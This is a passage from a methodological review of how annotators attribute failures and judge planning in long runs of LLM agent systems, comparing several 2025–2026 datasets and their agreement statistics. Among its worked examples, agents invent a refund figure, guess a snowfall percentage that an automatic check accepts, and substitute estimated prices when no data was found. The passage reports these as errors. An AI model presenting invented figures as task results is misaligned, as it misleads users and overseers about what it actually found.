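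At least three steps could be the decisive error: the decision to scroll, the impossible instruction and the unrelated click. Which one an annotator chooses depends on what they think of the plan to scroll. If a better first plan would have found the page, the decisive error is the decision to scroll, even though the system soon abandoned that plan. An annotator who thinks scrolling was slow but workable would look for a later error, and would then have to choose between two agents that were both at fault.

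### Missing information or a missed page

Zhang and colleagues give an example of why labelling took so long. When an agent searches the web for information and doesn't find it, the annotator has to go through the browser history and visit each site to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. Even then, the annotator often can't tell from the record of the run whether the task was hard or the plan was poor. If the information was missing from every site the agent visited, the agent may have been looking in the wrong places.

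Websites can also change between a run and its annotation. An annotator who visits the town's website a week after the permit run might easily find the fee schedule and conclude that the agent overlooked it. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Repair or Resample?* when they replayed recorded runs. Wikipedia had answered one agent's request normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

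In another example, a user wants to know the refund for orders cancelled in February 2023. The agent had received a placeholder where the shop's web address should have been. Its first request failed, and so did a second one with "https://" added. It then answered 58.99, when the correct amount was 406.53. The annotators marked the first failed request as the point where the run went wrong. But the agent apparently had no way to reach the shop, so a different action at that step would not have produced the right amount. The agent's own mistake was to invent a number, and correcting that mistake would have led it to report that it could not complete the task.

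Who&When has a less visible problem of this kind. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the text of its records and found that the model provider's content filter had blocked the orchestrator and ended its work in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The experts blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Some of these labels may still be right, since an agent that wasted fewer steps might have finished before the filter blocked the orchestrator. But it's hard to say whether an earlier error was decisive when the agents lost their chance to recover from it.

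### Labels from complete records

Annotators of Who&When also lacked some information that the agents had. The dataset records what each agent wrote, but not all the instructions and messages the agent received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of failure from these records in at least 21% of the runs. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, also includes the agents' inputs. It has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent.

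Three annotators with at least a year's experience of building such systems labelled the runs in three similar rounds. In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. If alpha was calculated with step numbers as unordered labels, 0.64 means that two annotators chose the same step in roughly two-thirds of runs, since most runs have too many steps for them to agree often by chance. It's unclear how many runs this covers. Chen and colleagues write that the annotators divided the runs evenly in the first round, but alpha can only be calculated from runs that at least two people labelled.

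The complete records may have made it easier for the annotators to agree, but no group of people labelled the same runs without them. Only model judges were tested both ways. One judge chose the same step as the annotators in 30% of runs when it saw the complete record, and in 17% when it saw only what the agents had written.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive error differently from Who&When. Its annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, which is close to the definition in *EmbodiedLab*. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later, TraceElephant counts the missed check as the decisive error, while Who&When would count the invention. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether one group of annotators was better than the other.

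In Magentic-One and SWE-agent, the labelled steps cluster near the start, and Chen and colleagues link them to initial planning. Under this definition, runs with poor plans should get later labels, because the agents can usually change a plan before it makes failure inevitable. Perhaps the annotators blamed a bad first plan even when there was still time to replace it. Checking this would require showing whether failure was already inevitable at those early steps, which is difficult to do by reading.

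### Running the correction

The annotators in both studies judged what a correction would have done without trying it. Ma and colleagues did try corrections, although a language model proposed them. The model picked a suspected error and changed the plan or an instruction at that point, and the agents continued from there. In Magentic-One, this turned 28% of failed GAIA runs and 18% of failed AssistantBench runs into successes. Sometimes several corrections each repaired the same run.

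A run that succeeds after a correction may have succeeded by luck. Luan and colleagues measured how often this could happen, using 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They restarted each task from the beginning up to three times, without correcting anything or telling the agents what had gone wrong. The restarts produced a success for 37 of the 536 runs (6.9%). They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of these 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. The model was at temperature zero throughout, which is supposed to make its output as predictable as possible.

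One of the apparent repairs was a guess. The task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. Neither the original run nor the rerun obtained the weather data. In the rerun, the agent answered 30% and said it was relying on general patterns, and the automatic check accepted the answer. Someone comparing the two runs to find the decisive error would therefore be looking for a correction that was never made.

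To reduce the effect of luck, Luan and colleagues built a system that replays a run exactly as recorded up to a chosen step, then lets the agents act freely. An automatic detector chose a suspicious step, and the agents received a note there about what seemed wrong. One such intervention per run repaired 108 runs, or 20%. A general instruction to recheck the work, given at a randomly chosen step, repaired 20 runs, or 3.7%. So a specific diagnosis helps, though the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of step or the content of the note made the difference.

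The researchers used the steps that human annotators had marked only to see whether a failure would recur, not to test corrections. When they replayed a run up to the marked step and changed nothing, the same failure recurred in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when they restarted the whole task. A language model decided whether two failures were the same, so these figures are approximate. Even so, the agents often behaved differently the second time without any correction.

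A fair test of a decisive error would therefore compare two success rates:

effect of the correction = success rate with the correction − success rate when replaying from the same step without it

If a correction raises the chance of success from 5% to 30%, a single corrected rerun would still fail 70% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the annotator had picked the wrong step. With ten reruns with the correction and ten without, there would be a 97% chance of at least one success in the corrected group, but also a 40% chance of at least one in the uncorrected group. Testing the annotator's choice would therefore require comparing the number of successes in each group, probably with more than ten reruns in each.

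Even a right correction might not save a run that has a second fault. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the failure in 95 runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 34 of the 95, the model found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. The researchers report checking only 11 cases by hand, and those were for another comparison, so the true number could be quite different.

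### Agreeing on the step but not on the problem

Luan and colleagues had three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds independently label every run, so their labels are more informative about agreement than those in Who&When. The annotators looked for the earliest step with an error that someone could act on and that led to the failure. They also recorded which of four kinds of problem were present and which was the main one. A fourth annotator then read each run and its three labels and made the final decision.

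All three of the first annotators fully supported the final label in 187 of the 536 runs (34.9%), and none of them did in another 100. Full support was a strict standard, requiring the same step, the same type of step, the same main problem and exactly the same set of problems. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs. They disagreed more often about what was wrong with it, and chose exactly the same set of problems in 52.2%.

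The agreement on steps may partly reflect how early these runs went wrong. In 71% of them, only two or three recorded events came before the step in the final label, so annotators looking for the earliest error had few steps to choose from. The same people might agree less on much longer runs.

Of the four problem labels, "repeated or stalled progress" is the closest to strategy. To use it, annotators had to decide that the agent had repeated itself after it was clear that the current plan could not succeed. A first failed attempt did not count, nor did a justified retry. Annotators agreed much less on this label than on the other three. Its Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.37, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for the others.

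The fourth annotator added the stalled-progress label to 86 runs where none of the first three had used it, or 30% of the 288 runs that ended up with the label. Perhaps the first three had overlooked many failing plans, or perhaps the fourth was quicker to call a plan hopeless. A single reviewer's decision can't settle who was right, but this suggests that people who agree on where a run went wrong can still disagree about whether the plan was failing.

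### Does a poor plan have a decisive step?

Discussion among experts does not seem to remove the uncertainty. Ma and colleagues re-read 29 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, whose labels had been through all three rounds, and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. However, the reviewers had already compared the labels with models' answers, which may have influenced which labels they doubted.

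*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that there is often no single right answer about which step caused a failure. Kim and colleagues recruited three annotators through technical interviews and trial tasks, and had them independently label every step of 289 runs. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and for each one they explained the problem and what the agent should have done. The annotators disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases.

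In and colleagues attribute the disagreements to different ideas of a correct strategy. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and would therefore mark the decision to write code as an error. Another thinks it is acceptable to start by writing code and would look for the error in the code or its results. Some of the disagreements in the dataset may still be ordinary mistakes by annotators, which readers can check using the written explanations.

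The language model that re-read the Who&When runs for Wang and colleagues also traced many failures back to the plan. In 37 of 88 runs, it placed the origin of the failure before the step the experts labelled, usually because the plan or a list of assumed facts already contained the error. In 56 of the full 95 runs, it judged that restarting the agents from just before the error would not have helped, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which the agents would have followed again.

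The supplier run from the first section shows why it is hard to assign such a fault to one step. Opening one more supplier's page is only a small mistake, but each time the agent does it, it misses another chance to export the table.

One annotator might choose step 1, because the agent should have looked for an export button first. Another might choose step 20, when the agent had checked ten suppliers and could have worked out that it would run out of steps. They agree that the plan was poor and why, but an agreement statistic based on steps would count them as disagreeing. If they had also written down what the agent should have done, as In and colleagues asked their annotators to do, both would have said to export the table.

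## Agreement on runs of 150 steps

Many of the runs in which experts looked for a decisive error were short. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Who&When, had people look for the decisive error in much longer runs. Their dataset contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks from five existing benchmarks: 685 involve planning trips, 177 using websites, 170 repairing software or working at a command line, and 108 completing service tasks that need several tools. In each run, two or more roles share the work, such as a planner, an agent that acts and an agent that checks.

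For each run, annotators named the responsible role and the root cause. The root cause is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error, if the error was relevant to the failure and no agent had repaired it by the end. Later steps that carry out the error, repeat it or fail to catch it don't count. If one agent follows another's flawed instruction, the root cause is the step that gave the instruction. Unlike the Who&When definition, this definition doesn't require that correcting the step would have saved the run.

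This last rule helps with judging plans because it assigns the error to the step where an agent made the plan, not the step where the damage appeared. In one 162-step coding run, the root cause is an instruction at step 27 to add a new parser but not to connect it to the function that needed it. The annotators did not rate the plans themselves, but 407 of the final labels across the dataset (36%) assign the error to a role that Zhang and colleagues class as a planner. These labels don't separate planning errors from other errors, because a planner can make an arithmetic mistake and an agent that only carries out instructions can choose a poor way to do so.

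### Half an hour per run

The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. They first labelled 100 calibration runs to practise navigating long records, tracing errors back and writing down evidence. The definition and decision rules did not change afterwards. In the main stage, each student independently read the task, the record and the result of the benchmark's automatic check, then submitted a role, a step and a written reason. Because they saw the result, they knew that every run had failed, and hindsight may have made some early choices look more obviously wrong than they were.

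A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, wrote summaries to help the students navigate the runs. It was instructed to describe what happened factually and not to judge the cause. The students had to support their labels with evidence from the task and the original record, not from the summaries.

The students typically took 30 to 40 minutes per label. The average record has about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, which would take about two hours to read at an ordinary speed. Annotators in the study by In and colleagues had to judge every step and spent about 31 minutes on runs that averaged 33 steps, or nearly a minute per step. The students had about 13 seconds per step, so they probably used the summaries to decide which parts to read.

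Students can still be misled by a summary even when they cite the original evidence. If a summary said that an agent "recorded five places to stay with their two-night prices", a student would have little reason to check whether the prices covered two nights. Two students who read the same summary could miss the same error and still agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues had no group that worked without summaries, so it's unclear whether the summaries helped the students or misled them.

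Of the 1,041 runs with complete labels from the main stage, 747 had one label, 286 had two and eight had three. Matching labels became final, and two experts settled differences after reading the original material and the students' reasons. A final check covered every run, including those from calibration, and was the only test of the student's label for the 747 runs that had just one. It led the researchers to exclude 60 of the 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence.

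### Twenty steps apart

The agreement figures come from before the experts stepped in. They compare pairs of students who labelled the same run.

| | Calibration | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of labels | 296 | 310 |
| Same role | 53.7% | 66.1% |
| Same step | 24.7% | 40.3% |
| Within five steps | 37.8% | 50.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 46.6% | 38.1% |

In the main stage, pairs of students chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. If each run has one correct answer, at least about 30% of their labels are wrong.

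When two students disagreed about the step, they had usually found different problems. Of the 185 pairs that disagreed, 118 were more than 20 steps apart. Only 31 were within five steps of each other, as might happen when one student marks a decision and the other marks the action that followed. Students who blamed the same role chose the same step 59% of the time, while the median distance between steps was 42 when they blamed different roles.

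The 66.1% figure also overstates agreement on the role, because some roles are to blame far more often than others, which makes chance agreement more likely. If the runs with several labels came from the five benchmarks in the same proportions as the full dataset, two students picking roles at random at the published frequencies would agree about 30% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.5.

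The students agreed more in the main stage than during calibration, perhaps because they had practised or because the calibration runs were harder. No group did the main stage without practice, so it is unclear how much practice helped, if at all.

These labels can still help compare automatic methods. Zhang and colleagues scored six methods on the 294 runs with several labels, choosing one student's label at random for each run, and repeated this 10,000 times. The same method found the exact step in the most runs every time. On the full dataset, it matched the final label in 24.1% of runs. Two people matched each other only 40.3% of the time, so some of the method's apparent errors may be defensible.

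### A nightly price read as a total

One run in *LongRCA Bench* shows why the root cause can be so far from the end. A user wanted a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale, for at most $1,200. The run has 223 steps, and the error survived several checks:

- At step 72, the agent in charge of lodging received a list of properties with prices.
- At steps 73 to 77, it recorded five of them as if each price covered both nights. One entry was an apartment at "$317 for 2 nights", although $317 was the price of one night.
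- At step 83, it recommended this apartment and calculated what was left of the budget. At step 86, the planner assigned the remainder to food and activities.
- A checking agent approved the budget. It later checked the lodging again, after the transport had changed, and kept the same price.
- Near the end, the manager agent found a mistake in the food and activities budget and corrected it from $357 to $257, but left the lodging at $317.

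The flights cost $596 and two nights of lodging cost $634, so the trip came to $1,230 before food. The final itinerary doesn't give a lodging price, so an annotator who read only the end of the run could not have found the error. Even an annotator who saw the manager's correction might have concluded that the budget had been properly checked.

The final label, step 73, seems reasonable but is open to objection. The selected apartment was recorded at step 74, and the record doesn't show that the entry at step 73 caused that one. A student who chose step 74 would have found the same error but been counted as disagreeing about the exact step. The search result also didn't say whether prices were per night. TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, defines them that way, but an annotator who didn't know this could easily have missed the error.

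The third objection is more serious, because the benchmark's check flagged the itinerary for breaking commonsense rules and never ran the budget test. The price error was real, but correcting it might not have made the run succeed. The error meets the *LongRCA Bench* definition only if "relevant to the failure" includes problems that the check did not record.

Another trip-planning run bears more directly on whether a failure came from a poor plan or a hard task. The lodging agent searched for places to stay in the required cities and found nothing suitable. At step 84 of 162, it proposed using estimated industry-average prices instead, and the final label identifies this as the root cause. Whether a better plan existed depends on what another search would have found. If there was no suitable lodging to find, the agent could do no better than report that, as in the permit run. Inventing prices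 was a mistake either way, so the label can be right even if we don't know how hard the task was.

### Exploring an idea or settling on it

An agent may be following a good plan even when something it tries doesn't work. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) accounts for this in the annotation guideline for its RootSE dataset, which contains 102 failed coding-agent runs averaging 52 steps. An agent can try out several ideas, including wrong ones, without annotators counting any of them as an error. They mark an error only once the agent commits to a wrong approach.

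Suppose an agent is fixing a program that shows dates one day late. It suspects the time zone setting, opens the relevant file, sees that the setting is correct and moves on to the code that reads dates. Its first guess was wrong, but an annotator who marked the check as an error would be penalizing good strategy. It would have been poor strategy to rewrite the time zone code without testing the guess and spend the rest of the run on that.

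The rule also narrows down where a bad plan begins. In the supplier run, opening one supplier's page to see what it contains is exploration. The agent settles on its plan around step 3, when it starts working through the list without looking for another way. Two annotators who would otherwise have chosen step 1 and step 20 have a reason to choose the same step.

It may still be hard to tell when an agent has settled on an approach, because agents don't always say so. Annotators can also see what happened next, so they may call a step exploration if the agent later changed course and commitment if it didn't, even if the agent was equally open to other ideas both times.

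Two annotators, each with three years of experience in software development, independently labelled all 102 runs. Their kappa for the exact step was 0.78, far above what the students achieved. They then discussed their disagreements, and a third expert helped to settle the rest. The rule may have contributed to the high agreement, but there was no group that labelled the runs without it, and two other features of the study would also have helped. The annotators had drafted the guideline themselves, together with the third expert. The runs were also unusually clear cases, because the researchers started with 500 and removed

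- 88 with ambiguous task descriptions
- 48 whose tests checked requirements that the description did not mention
- 262 that did not have exactly one failing test

The first two filters remove runs in which the task itself may have been at fault, which makes it easier to attribute a failure to the agent. The third removes runs that may have failed for several reasons. Annotators of ordinary runs have to judge both kinds.

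Wang and colleagues also tested 30 of the labels. For each one, the annotators replaced the marked step with a better one, without looking at the reference solution, and the agent continued from there. All 30 runs succeeded, a much higher rate than in the studies where a language model chose the correction. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered. However, the researchers report no reruns from the same steps without a correction. A correction at a later step might also have worked, so the test doesn't show that the annotators had found the earliest decisive error.

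Plans that go wrong early may be the hardest to label. When the error was in the first fifth of the run, the automatic method in *TrajAudit* matched the annotators in 19% to 26% of runs, depending on the language model it used. When the error was near the middle, it matched them in 54% to 57%. In 81% of its wrong answers, the method picked a step that was too late, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 14.5 steps. Wang and colleagues say one reason is that some agents misunderstand the problem before they change any code. The method then picks the step where the misunderstanding first becomes visible, a mistake that human annotators could also make.

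### Length and agreement

It's hard to show that agreement falls as runs get longer, though it seems likely to. Zhang and colleagues report results by length only for automatic methods, not for the students' agreement. Their best method found the exact step in 34.8% of runs with up to 63 steps. In each group of longer runs, it did so in 18.5% to 23.6%, with no steady decline as length increased further. The longer groups also contain different kinds of task.

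In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to label 400 failed customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and a set of failed coding runs, which averaged 120. Three people from a pool of 20 marked the earliest decisive error in each run. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 91.2% of the time on the shorter runs and 66.7% of the time on the longer ones.

The second figure is too high because it leaves out the 24 coding runs, of the original 110, in which all three annotators chose different steps. Including them would lower it to about 52%. The gap isn't necessarily due to length, though, since coding runs may be harder to judge than customer service runs at any length. The annotators also saw suggestions from three language models before choosing a step, which may have raised agreement in both groups.

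Annotators also recorded whether the error arose in planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification. Of their labels, this one comes closest to a judgment of strategy. Agreement on it also fell, from 84.0% on the shorter runs to 61.8% on the longer ones.

A smaller study in *TRAJDEBUG* suggests why length might matter. Three undergraduates marked every error in 50 failed runs from older datasets and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. Longer runs had more errors, so an annotator looking for the decisive one had more candidates to choose from. According to the final labels, the agents later repaired 62% of the errors that were not decisive. But the undergraduates often disagreed about whether an error had been repaired, had persisted or had never mattered (kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.54 for whether a step was wrong). The paper also says that a label for what happened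 to an error counted only if all three agreed, which is hard to reconcile with every error having one. The students who worked on *LongRCA Bench* had to judge whether agents had repaired their errors in much longer runs.

Taken together, the studies seem to show a steady decline:

| Runs | Average steps | Agreement on the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 | 91.2% |
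| Wang and colleagues, coding | 52 | kappa 0.78 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 120 | 66.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, five benchmarks | 156 | 40.3% |

However, the rows also differ in the tasks, the annotators, the definition of the error, the help annotators received and how many unclear runs the researchers removed. The steps also differ in size. In the trip-planning run, one output from the lodging agent accounts for five of the 223 steps.

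Short runs can also produce a lot of disagreement. The runs that In and colleagues used averaged 33 steps in one group and 8 in the other. Of the steps that at least one of their three experts marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. Shortening the record would probably not remove disagreements about the right strategy.

In long runs, judgments of success seem to stay more reliable than judgments about where a plan went wrong. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI labelled agent runs on long computer tasks that involve several applications. On the runs that two students labelled independently, they agreed 89% to 99% of the time about whether the agent had completed the task, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. An annotator can often check success from the final state of the files, however long the run, but has to go back through the steps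 to find where a plan went wrong.

The 294 runs with several labels in *LongRCA Bench* would allow a better test of how run length affects agreement. Trip planning supplies 60% of the dataset, so it may have enough runs with several labels to compare shorter and longer ones within the same benchmark, with the same pool of students and the same rules. This test would need the students' separate labels, but the *LongRCA Bench* files on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face contain only the final role, step and reason for each run.

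## Asking annotators to rate the plan

Most of the labels described so far reflect the annotator's opinion of the plan only indirectly. In other annotation schemes, annotators judge planning explicitly, either by marking planning errors or by giving the whole run a planning score.

### Planning errors in TRAIL

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, published 148 runs in which annotators had marked 841 errors. In most of the runs, agents answer GAIA questions by searching the web. In the rest, an agent tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems from real software projects. Four of the error categories come under planning and coordination:

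- context handling failures, in which the agent loses track of information or instructions
- resource abuse, in which it repeats tool calls needlessly
- goal deviation, in which it drifts away from the task
- task orchestration errors, in which it manages the parts of the task badly

None of these is simply a poor plan. An agent with a bad plan can avoid at least three of them if it remembers its instructions, stays on task and works steadily. In the supplier run, an annotator might call the page visits resource abuse, although the agent never opened the same page twice. Another might call them a tool selection error because the agent ignored the export button, but TRAIL puts that category under reasoning.

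The four annotators had experience in software engineering and debugging from logs. They read each run step by step and recorded every error's category, location, evidence and impact. This took about 30 minutes for a web run and 40 for a coding run. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which brought the total to about 110 minutes for a web run and 120 for a coding run.

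Deshpande and colleagues describe the agreement as high because reviewers revised the labels of only 5.6% of 444 steps in 30 coding runs and 5.3% of 697 steps in 33 web runs. But a reviewer who corrects existing labels may accept many that they would not have chosen themselves. Most steps also contain no error, so reviewers often had nothing to change. If the reviewed runs had errors at the same rate as the rest of the dataset, reviewers changed about one step for every six that contained an error. Resource abuse, the category closest to an inefficient strategy, was one of the most disputed. It accounted for a third of the changes in coding runs and about a fifth in web runs.

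The annotators also gave each run a "plan optimality" rating from 1 to 5. The rating covers how well the agent planned the task, whether it carried everything out properly, and whether it chose the best alternative when the system failed. The supplier agent planned badly but carried out its plan without mistakes. Two annotators could agree on both points and still give it a 2 and a 4, because each has to decide how to combine those judgments into one rating.

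Deshpande and colleagues compared the human ratings only with ratings from language models. On the web runs, the correlation between human and model ratings of plan optimality ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 across eight models. Without a second human rating, there is no way to tell whether the models judged plans badly or the human ratings were inconsistent.

Two features of the study also make it harder to tell a poor plan from a hard task. The annotators did not look up anything outside the record, so when a search found nothing, they couldn't check whether the information existed elsewhere. The researchers also limited the length of the agent's output in the coding runs and used prompts that forced it to explore, in order to provoke errors, so an agent that seems to wander may be following its instructions.

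### Following a poor plan faithfully

A second group of researchers sorted TRAIL's errors again, using measures that separate the plan from its execution. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, propose a framework named after goals, plans and actions. Each measure gets a score from 0 to 3, and four of them bear on strategy:

- Plan quality is how well the plan suits the goal. The best plan divides the task into as few workable parts as possible and uses the most suitable available tool for each.
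- Plan adherence is how closely the agent's actions follow its plan, whether or not the plan is good.
- Execution efficiency is how directly the actions lead to the goal, whatever the plan was.
- Logical consistency is whether each step follows from the information and instructions the agent already had.

Suppose the supplier agent knows that it has 200 steps. It opens the portal, where the export button is in plain view, and writes down a plan to open each of the 240 suppliers' pages, note the expiry date and report the certificates that have expired. It does exactly this until it runs out of steps. An annotator might score the run like this:

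| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 0 | The plan needs 480 steps |
| Plan adherence | 2 or 3 | Every action comes from the plan, but the agent never reaches the report |
| Execution efficiency | 0 to 2 | The agent repeats nothing, but it could have finished in ten steps |
| Logical consistency | 2 or 3 | Each step follows from the last, but the plan ignores the step limit |

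High adherence here only means that the agent kept to a bad plan. If it had noticed the export button at step 20 and used it without announcing a new plan, the purchasing department would have got its list, but the agent's adherence score would have been lower.

The plan quality scale is also less strict about waste than about failure. With 500 steps, the same plan would work, but it would take nearly fifty times as long as it should. It would probably still get a 1 or 2, because the middle scores cover plans that seem feasible but include unnecessary steps.

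Jia and colleagues wrote these measures mainly for language models that act as judges. Under the instructions for plan quality, the judge must score the original plan using only the tools and information available when the agent wrote it, and ignore anything the agent did later, including its final answer. A human annotator could do the same by reading the record only up to the plan, which would protect against outcome bias and hindsight bias.

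But this rule leaves out some strategies. If the agent never states a plan, the judge must report that it can't find one rather than infer one from the agent's actions. The judge also assesses a revised plan only if the agent makes one. Suppose the supplier agent had written its plan before opening the portal, without knowing how many suppliers there were. The plan might have been reasonable at the time, and the mistake would be failing to revise it when the export button appeared. The plan quality score has no obvious place for that mistake.

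Two annotators independently assigned each of the 570 errors in TRAIL's web runs to one or more measures, and a third checked the results. They assigned 32 errors (6%) to plan quality, 125 (22%) to plan adherence, and about 45% each to execution efficiency and logical consistency.

Poor plans may still be common. TRAIL's original annotators had no category for them and looked for errors step by step, so they may have recorded no error when an agent carried out a bad plan without mistakes. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, which are easier to point to, make up 42% of the errors in TRAIL.

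One annotator gave each run its whole-run scores and another verified them, so each run has one agreed human score, not two independent ones. The published reliability figures therefore concern the model judge. On 59 test runs, with the two middle scores merged, the judge matched the human score in 86% of runs for plan adherence and 69% for plan quality. When the judge scored the same runs five times, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for plan adherence and 0.63 for plan quality, which was the lowest of the six measures tested.

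People may find plan quality harder to score too. To judge adherence, an annotator can compare each action with a written plan, but to judge quality, they have to think of a better plan the agent could have made. Consistent scores can still differ from human ones, though. The judge was most consistent on execution efficiency, with an alpha of 0.93, but matched the human score in only 36% of runs.

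### Repetition that the task justifies

Annotators can easily mistake sensible behaviour for a sign of a bad plan. An agent that runs the same tests five times may be stuck, or it may be checking five different changes. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instructed annotators to decide whether a suspicious pattern was a real defect given the task, and not to mark repetition or failure alone as a defect.

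Two people with experience of coding agents independently labelled 200 coding runs for 11 kinds of defect, and a third settled disagreements. They marked each defect in a run as present, absent or exempt. "Exempt" meant that the run matched the defect's pattern but the task justified it. The annotators noted their reasons where needed.

One of the defects is the duplicate step, where the agent repeats a very similar tool call although nothing relevant has changed. The written exemptions cover tests that the agent reruns to check its work, commands whose results vary over time, and deliberate batch processing. In the permit run, the agent tried the town's website again after finding it down. An annotator could mark this as exempt because the site might have come back. The mark would show that the annotator had noticed the repetition and thought it was justified.

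Across all 11 defects, the two annotators gave the same label 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. They agreed more often on duplicate steps (89%, kappa 0.77) and also agreed well on long chains (kappa 0.75), which are runs that keep growing without consolidating their progress. Agreement was lower for defects that depend on how the agent's work and tools fit together, where the lowest kappa was 0.47.

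The annotators used the exemption in about 5% of cases overall and 8% for duplicate steps. He and colleagues report that their automatic detectors raised more false alarms without the exemption rules. No one labelled the runs without these rules, so it's unclear how much the rules helped the annotators.

The instruction to consider the task may have made repetition easier to judge, but it did not require annotators to decide whether the whole plan was failing. Luan and colleagues' annotators did have to decide this for the stalled-progress label, and their kappa was 0.37. The two studies used different runs and annotators, so the gap in kappa is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that people agree more easily that an agent is repeating itself than that its plan cannot work.

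The exemptions can also excuse a poor plan. The supplier agent's page visits are exempt from the duplicate-step label because it is deliberately processing a batch. It also writes down a new date every two steps, so it is arguably consolidating its progress and doesn't have a long chain either. The category that best fits the overlooked export button is "weak tool", which covers a useful tool that agents seldom find, using something clumsier instead. But under that label the fault is the tool's, an annotator would need to see many runs to know that agents seldom find it, and the label's kappa is 0.47. To catch the supplier agent, the batch-processing exemption would have to exclude cases where a much shorter route was visible.

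### Eleven steps or twenty-two

People and models may not even agree on which steps contain planning. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label what agents were doing at each step of nearly 28,000 runs. As a check, one person labelled 56 steps from eight of the runs. The person found planning in 11 steps and the model in 22, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.22.

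These figures imply that the person and the model had seven marked steps in common, so the model missed four of the person's 11 steps and marked 15 that the person did not. Even if the model had found all 11, kappa could not have exceeded 0.55, because the model used the label twice as often as the person did.

We can conclude little about human judgment from this result. With so few steps, the true kappa could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. Only one person took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether two people would agree. The label also records only whether the agent was planning, not whether it planned well. When the supplier agent writes down its plan to open 240 pages, the correct label is "planning" regardless of whether the plan is good.

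### A rating, a list of errors or a choice between two runs

No published study seems to have had people judge the same agent runs in different formats to see which best captures strategy. The evidence for each format therefore comes from studies that used one of them, and from a comparison in another field.

Rating the whole run is the most direct way for annotators to judge an agent's approach, but they may use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Written definitions for each score can reduce such differences, but only if they cover one thing at a time, and those in TRAIL's plan optimality scale cover more than one.

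For *AdaPlanBench* (2026), eight annotators with doctoral-level training rated the final plans from 240 agent runs on eight five-point scales. Only one person rated each run, so we can't tell from the ratings how much people agree about plans. The way the researchers assigned the runs is still worth copying, because each annotator read ten runs for each of three tasks and could use the other attempts to judge how hard each task was.

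A list of errors is easier to check than a rating because each entry points to evidence, but compiling the list takes time. Annotators in *Counsel* (2026) needed 20 to 30 minutes per run even though they only reviewed errors that a model had already flagged.

The main problem is how to count a bad plan. One annotator might count the supplier agent's plan as a single error, while another with the same objection might count each of the 100 page visits as an error. The error categories also affect what annotators notice. If no category covers alternatives the agent overlooked, annotators will probably miss many poor strategies.

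When annotators label runs from a list of categories, their raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because most categories don't apply to most runs. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people used 17 error codes to label agents' runs on reasoning problems with checkable answers. On the 42 runs left after screening, they agreed 86.8% of the time on whether a code applied, but kappa was only 0.47. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

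A third format is to show annotators two runs of the same task and ask which is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had two annotators do this independently. On 80 pairs of runs that required complex planning, their kappa was 0.71, which corresponds to agreement on about 85% of pairs if each run was equally likely to be the better one. Kappa was higher for the three other kinds of task, and was highest, at 0.86, when annotators judged whether an agent had properly refused an unsafe request.

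The planning figure is probably too high for ordinary runs. Language models had scored the runs beforehand, and the researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous, then kept only pairs where another model comparison confirmed the preference. Runs across the whole benchmark were also short, with a median of nine turns. The criteria for planning tasks gave the lowest score to any agent that invented a tool's result, so the better run didn't always have the better plan, and some choices may have been about honesty rather than planning.

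Even so, pairs have an advantage for judging strategy. Both agents face the same task with the same tools, so the difficulty of the task can't explain why one run is clearly better. An annotator can also see an alternative instead of imagining one. Someone who has never used the supplier portal might not notice the export button in the first agent's run, but would notice it when the second agent pressed it.

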